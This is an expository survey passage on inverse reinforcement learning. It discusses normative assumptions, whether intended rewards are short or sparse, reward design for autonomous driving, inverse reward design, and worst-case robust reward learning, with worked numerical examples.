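Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief about the reward or the planner a "normative assumption" if an observer needs it to choose between compatible pairs but cannot deduce it from observations. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting against her own interests. *Learning human preferences* lists some candidates, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine that already understood human concepts might only need to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

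Two weak assumptions together exclude all four of the bad explanations in the table of planners, though not the milder errors of the chocolate auction. The first is that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This excludes the zero reward, under which nobody can do better than random, and both rewards with the wrong sign, but it leaves the copying reward, under which people do perfectly. The second is that the reward depends only on states. This excludes the copying reward, but on its own it would leave the zero reward and the negated one.

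Another of Armstrong and Mindermann's reviewers objected that existing methods give good results and come with guarantees, even though nobody expects them to find the true reward. Those methods succeed because they make such assumptions. Ng and Russell assume perfect planning. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that people search only a limited distance ahead, and Scobee and Sastry assume that the goal is known. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues that comes close to the setting of the conjecture, because it uses a prior over utility functions based on program length. The method avoids the problem by assuming a fixed planner that takes the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise.

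Some methods assume a particular reason for people's mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models an agent that chooses how closely to look at its situation and incurs an information cost for doing so. Apparent carelessness may then be a choice to limit that cost. The method observes the agent in at least two environments and returns a set of possible utilities and information costs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people improve, rather than that they are already nearly optimal. In one version, the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero, and in the other its behaviour approaches that of a noisily rational planner. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that no guarantee is possible for others.

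An observer can also assume the reward and infer the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions research that assumes a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the server's choices give evidence about their beliefs. The review also notes that economists often take the discount factor as known, or assume that people's expectations match the true probabilities.

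*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and tries to assume as little as possible. It supposes that a person has the same biases in many tasks, so the observer sees one planner with several rewards, as with the hockey teams. This assumption doesn't exclude an agent that minimises the negative of every reward, so the method also pushes the inferred planner towards optimality. The push can be weak, because it only has to determine the sign of the rewards, not the details of the biases.

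Someone who can't defend any such assumption may do better not to pick a single reward. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises the economist Milton Friedman for advising scientists to choose one of the hypotheses that fit the evidence, partly for its simplicity. It argues that the relevance of Occam's razor to decisions "is not evident". The alternative is to work out what follows from each plausible hypothesis. In the auction, that would mean keeping all six explanations and asking the bidder before replacing her milk chocolate with dark.

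Nearly all these methods also assume that the person has a single reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers someone with two competing utilities and no settled way to trade them off. If she is forced to choose between options she can't compare, she seems to make random errors, even if she is fully rational. Suppose she picks each of two careers half the time. Under a noisily rational model, this implies that the careers are equally good for her. If one of them then comes with a pay rise and she still picks each half the time, the model implies that the extra money is worth nothing to her.

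## Whether intended rewards are in fact sparse or short

Picking the simplest reward makes sense if the rewards people have in mind tend to be simple. The best-known argument that they do comes from early work on IRL by Abbeel and Ng, who say that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that a reward function is a more succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task than a policy or a value function.

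Studies of movement provide some evidence that a short reward can account for complicated behaviour. Minimising jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, explains how primates move their limbs, and minimising changes in torque explains the paths of human arms. But researchers usually built such rewards by hand, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the search for a simple reward fails.

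### Short compared with a policy

Abbeel and Ng compare the length of a reward with that of a policy, whereas a simplicity prior compares rewards with one another. The policy table for the 1,000-by-1,000 grid took 2.3 million bits, so a reward of 10,000 bits, less than half a percent of that, is a succinct definition of the task. But a rival reward that leaves out one 20-bit condition starts out about a million times more probable under the prior. The prior therefore favours the intended reward over a table that copies the behaviour, but not over a slightly simplified version of the same reward.

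Driving shows how long the list of conditions can get. Abbeel and Ng mention a safe following distance, the curb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, not changing lanes too often, and so on. They say they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. In a footnote, they suggest a driver's true reward may be "personal happiness". That is short in English, but a learning algorithm must be given it as a function of the states, which nobody knows how to write.

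### The complexity of human values

Yudkowsky argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) that human values are complex. The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* describes them as having high Kolmogorov complexity. Another article on the site, also titled *Complexity of value*, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, and claims that nobody could encode it in one page of Python. A page of 50 lines, with 60 characters per line and 8 bits per character, is 24,000 bits.

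The article gives two reasons. The items on the list don't seem to reduce to one another, even though people often pursue several at once. Many of the terms also seem to lack a short definition that separates valuable cases from worthless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite similar arguments from computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics to support their conjecture that reasonable explanations of human behaviour are long.

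These arguments make it plausible that human values take a long description, but they don't prove it. The article concedes that the question depends on metaethics, since one must first settle what would make a statement of human values correct. Much of the length may also come from describing facts about the world. "Friendship" would take many pages to define from scratch, but an observer who already has a detailed model of people could refer to it in a few bits.

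The intended reward for a warehouse robot covers situations nobody has yet observed, even though the robot doesn't need all of human values to fetch a box. A short reward for fetching the box captures everything the owner wants only as long as the robot can't affect anything else the owner cares about. If a child walks into the warehouse, the owner also wants the robot to avoid hurting the child, which the short reward leaves out.

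### Goals that people invent

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, collected goals from people instead of assuming a form for them. They showed participants a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to propose a single-player game with a score. They translated the 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Every program must state preferences, which describe how to play, and scoring rules. It can also include setup instructions for the room and conditions for ending the game.

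People reused a few ideas often. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 distinct structures in the programs, ignoring which objects each game involved. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, and the top three together describe throwing a ball into a bin. Half of the structures, 63, appeared only once.

Those 63 account for about 12% of uses, which implies about 525 uses in total, or about five per game. If further games resembled these, about 12% of their structures would be new, or roughly two for every three games. A language designed around the goals people have already described would therefore often lack a term needed to express the next one.

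Even when a language has names for all the structures a game needs, the rare structures have long names. A code that gives short names to common structures would need about 3.4 bits for a typical one of the five most common, and 9 bits for one that appears once. One participant's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. It uses two structures found in no other game, so a prior based on these frequencies makes it about 2,500 times less probable than a game with two common structures in their place.

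These results give some support to the idea that intended rewards are short, since a page or less of code captured the main content of a goal. But the task made short rewards more likely, because participants had to think of goals they could state and score. Davidson and colleagues say the translation into code probably lost something. The programs also leave out what participants took for granted. For example, someone who invents a throwing game rarely specifies that the player shouldn't break a window.

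A goal can also have a short description without being a place to reach. Davidson and colleagues mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. If there are 200 spaces, the record of which ones he has used can take 2²⁰⁰ values, and he gets the reward only for reaching the one in which every space is used. The goal is extremely sparse and can be described in one line, but a goal-state prior over parking spaces doesn't include it.

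Another approach is to learn what human goals look like instead of measuring their length. Davidson and colleagues trained a score to distinguish the 98 games from randomly corrupted versions. The score uses 89 properties of a program, including its size, whether any part is redundant and how closely its parts relate to each other. They then searched for new programs with high scores, and 100 people rated a selection of these alongside the real games.

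Raters found no significant difference between participants' games and generated games of the same general types on any of seven measures, including fun and human likeness. Generated games of types that no participant had invented did worse on several measures. So the learned score seems reliable mainly near the examples. It also measures only whether somebody might have such a goal, and an observer needs stronger evidence about the goal of one particular demonstrator.

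### Rewards that engineers write for driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and wrote out the rewards from ten of them in full. Eight of those ten rewards have three to five terms. The table gives four examples.

| Task | Terms in the reward |
|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection with a blocked view | −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision, 1 for getting across |
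| Driving through a crowd | −0.1 per step, −0.1 for changing speed, a collision penalty that grows with the square of the speed |
| Highway driving | More for higher speed, 0.5 for overtaking, −0.25 for changing lanes, −10 for a collision |
| Driving in a simulated town | Distance covered, gain in speed, collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk, overlap with the other lane |

Knox and colleagues list eight things that a driving reward should measure: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. None of the ten rewards has a term for fuel or wear. Anything without a term doesn't directly affect the reward, so a car rewarded for progress but not for comfort may accelerate and brake hard enough to make its passengers ill.

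In 13 of the 19 papers, Knox and colleagues also found reward terms that don't belong, because they specify how to drive, such as by keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, rather than what driving should achieve. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The intended reward therefore leaves out some of the published terms as well as adding others, and a prior on the number of features doesn't distinguish the right features from the wrong ones.

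A reward function can include the right term without giving it a sensible weight. Knox and colleagues compared two trips, one where the car stays parked and one where it drives well until it crashes halfway. They could estimate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher return (though one of the seven was for a racing game). In the highway reward, twenty overtakings make up for a collision.

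The intersection reward is one of the two that rank the parked car higher. Suppose the car has 20 seconds, or 100 steps, to cross, so that waiting the whole time gives a return of −1. If we ignore the small time penalty for a car that moves, crossing has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a collision is below 2 in 11, or about 18%. Knox and colleagues made more careful estimates and found that even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving with a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as they estimate a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old does.

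Published rewards seem to be short because of how engineers write them. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms until the trained car drove acceptably. This works much like a simplicity prior, since engineers add a term only when behaviour in the simulator shows that they need it. The length of these rewards is therefore weak evidence about the length of the reward the engineers intended.

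A weighted sum may not even have the right form. Suppose the reward is proportional to the share of the route covered. A taxi that always stops halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would remove the need for separate weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. "The expected profit to everyone affected" is about as short as "personal happiness", and most of the difficulty is again in defining it.

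### Tests with sparse rewards by construction

Even if intended rewards are often long, methods that look for short or sparse ones do well in experiments, partly because the experimenters choose the true rewards. In Abbeel and Ng's grid test, an average of about 6.4 of the 64 blocks carried a reward, and fewer than one grid in 100,000 would have 20 or more rewarded blocks. They also discarded grids with fewer than two. They chose sparse weights because these lead to interesting policies, which is a sensible reason in a test of imitation, but it means the test is not evidence that real rewards are sparse. The gridworld tests of sparse shaping also began with simple rewards.

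Suppose a method finds the intended reward in 95% of cases where that reward is sparse and in 10% of cases where it isn't. A benchmark of only sparse rewards will show 95% accuracy. If 30% of the rewards in actual use are sparse, the method's accuracy in use will be 35.5%. Running more trials on the same benchmark will make the 95% estimate more precise but won't reveal the lower accuracy in use.

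The effect is strongest when experimenters draw the true rewards from the prior that the method assumes. Bayesian inference with that prior then has the lowest possible expected error, whatever the prior is. Such a test can reveal a bug or a poor approximation, but a prior that favoured dense rewards would do equally well on true rewards drawn from it.

Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, which makes it hard to use the rewards of real people instead. Goals that people have written down, like the 98 games, partly solve this problem. Davidson and colleagues also recorded everything their participants did in the room. An experimenter could have people play one another's games and check whether a method recovers the rules from their play, including the rule about not breaking anything on the desk.

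### Requirements that no demonstration tests

The ban on breakages would be hard to infer if every block landed safely, because the throws would be equally probable with and without it, and the reward without it is shorter. In general, if a condition takes k bits to describe and the demonstrations never test it, a description-length prior makes the reward that omits it 2^k times more probable, and more such demonstrations don't change that ratio. With ten such conditions of 10 bits each, the reward that omits them all is 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable than the intended one.

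Other kinds of simplicity lead to the same omission. In maximum-entropy IRL, a feature that can't occur in the demonstration environment has a count of zero both in the data and under every model. The two counts always match, so even the smallest L1 penalty sets the feature's weight to zero. Constraint inference doesn't help either, because forbidding something the demonstrator couldn't have done makes the demonstrations no more probable.

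Zero is a natural value for an unknown weight in many statistical problems, where it means "no evidence of an effect". In a reward, a zero weight means the agent can do any amount of the thing without penalty. Suppose a robot trained without lava comes to a patch of it, and crossing saves four steps that each carry a penalty of 1. If the true penalty for lava is 100, crossing is a mistake, but a reward that gives lava zero weight makes it the best route.

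Keeping some probability on the longer reward may not be enough to keep the robot off the lava. Going round maximises the robot's expected return only if the probability of the 100-point penalty is above 4%. If describing the penalty takes 10 bits and the only alternative is no penalty, the prior gives it a probability of about 0.1%. The description would have to be shorter than 4.6 bits for the robot to go round.

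### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to stay uncertain about such weights. They consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot with certain training environments in mind. Instead of treating the written reward as the definition of what the designer wants, the robot treats it as evidence. The designer probably chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environments she was thinking of:

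P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return, in training, of the behaviour that the written reward produces)

Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to turn this model of the designer into a probability distribution over true rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the method needs a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior, but assumes nothing else about the space of true rewards.

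If the reward is linear and the training environment contains no lava, the true weight on lava has no effect on how well any written reward would have done, because none could have led the robot onto lava. The weight therefore cancels out of the calculation. If the prior also treats the weights as independent, the robot's beliefs about lava do not change, even when the written reward gives lava a weight of zero.

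The exact calculation is intractable because the robot would need to know how well each reward the designer might have written would have performed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by sampling some of those rewards or by planning with the written reward in the training environment and treating the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations. The second approximation is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, so an observer who has demonstrations instead of a written reward can be cautious in the same way.

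Uncertainty alone doesn't change what the robot does if it maximises expected reward, because that is the same as planning with the average weights. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a set of possible weights from the distribution and choose the path that does best in the worst case. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path, probably because no single sample then has to include a bad value for every kind of terrain.

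"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grids with a target to reach. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The true reward was to reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise all four kinds of terrain, and the experimenters picked the written reward at random. A robot that took that reward literally might cross the lava, while one using inverse reward design reliably avoided it.

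A second version gave the robot two sensors that agreed everywhere in training. On the test map, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. If the written reward relied on only one sensor, a robot that took it literally could go onto the lava. Since weights on the other sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. A sparsity prior would instead put all the weight on one sensor, because that uses fewer features.

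The harder versions had no feature for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. When she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 raw observations of familiar terrain, the cautious robot again avoided the lava. When she instead trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

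The rule makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer will be essential. Avoiding new squares was practical on maps where only 5% of squares were new. Even on those maps, a fixed route of 20 squares would have a 64% chance of including at least one new square if they were scattered independently. On a busy street, the robot might therefore find no acceptable route.

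The result also depends on the prior. Under a Laplace prior, the most probable weight for lava is zero, so a robot that uses only that weight ignores the lava. Half of the samples are negative, however, so a robot that uses the samples goes round it. Under a prior that puts 99% of its probability on exactly zero and splits the rest evenly between positive and negative weights, only one sample in 200 is negative on average. A robot that draws 100 samples then has a 39% chance of getting at least one in which lava is bad.

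### Choosing an answer for a known use

An observer can also do without a distribution over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole feasible set and choose whatever does best in the worst case for a stated use. The use comes with a set of possible answers, such as policies, and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad answer x would be if r were the true reward. When the task is to plan on a new map, the loss is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible. The criterion is

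choose x to minimise the largest L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

The smallest achievable worst-case loss also measures how far the data fall short for that use. Lazzati and Metelli call it the uninformativeness of the data. Under the condition from Skalse and colleagues, data either suffice for a use or don't, but uninformativeness is a matter of degree, and the error the data leave may be too small to matter.

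The zero reward is harmless in planning, because every policy has zero loss under it. If the user instead wants a reward as output, the best choice is a kind of centre of the feasible set, though this centre may lie outside the set.

Lazzati and Metelli developed an algorithm, Rob-ReL, to estimate how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return between the two policies that any feasible reward allows, and reports the midpoint. The worst-case error is half the distance between the two extremes. In their illustration, a person moves for five steps along a three-lane road and attaches values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to balls, squares and triangles. The algorithm had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, based on one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single paths. The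 true value was 0.39.

The feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL therefore reported the midpoint, 0.2, which could have been off by up to 0.82, while an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by up to 1.64. Because the range included both negative and positive values, the evidence didn't settle which policy the person prefers. A method that returned a single simple reward would have given a definite answer without showing this uncertainty.

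They also prove that the number of trajectories and iterations Rob-ReL needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of evidence with room to spare. No reward can do that if the evidence includes a demonstrator specified as exactly optimal, so the user has to allow the demonstrator at least a small shortfall.

On the three-state chain, the demonstrator who always moved right might have wanted to reach state 3 or to escape from state 1. On the changed map, where the way to 3 leads through 1, walking is worth 0.5 more than staying under the first motive and 0.5 less under the second. If only these two rewards remain, either choice risks a loss of 0.5. Under the criterion, the best choice is to toss a coin, which reduces the worst expected loss to 0.25. The user learns that the demonstrations don't help with this decision,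 and that asking the demonstrator a question would help more than any number of further demonstrations on the old map.

However, the criterion requires more than a simplicity prior does. The user has to know what the answer will be used for and how to measure a loss. Someone who wants one reward before deciding how to use it can only choose a central one, as Lazzati and Metelli do in their work on reward centroids. The rewards also need a common scale, because doubling the aversion to state 1 would lower the recommended chance of walking from a half to a third.

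The feasible set also has to be small enough to be useful. In the road example, the reward depended on three numbers. With a separate value for each combination of the 12 states, three actions and five steps, it would have depended on 180, and the same evidence would have left a far wider range of feasible rewards. Restricting the reward to a few features is itself a simplicity assumption, but the user makes it openly and can see how much uncertainty remains.

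Keeping every feasible reward doesn't by itself make an agent cautious about what the demonstrations left out. Suppose crossing the patch of lava saves four steps, and the lava could be worth anything from −100 to 100. Crossing risks a loss of 96, but going round risks a loss of 104, because the lava might be worth 100. The criterion therefore recommends crossing 52% of the time. If the user limits the range to between −100 and 0, the figure drops to 4%. To set that limit, the user has to know that lava may be harmful but won't be beneficial, which demonstrations on a map without lava can't show.
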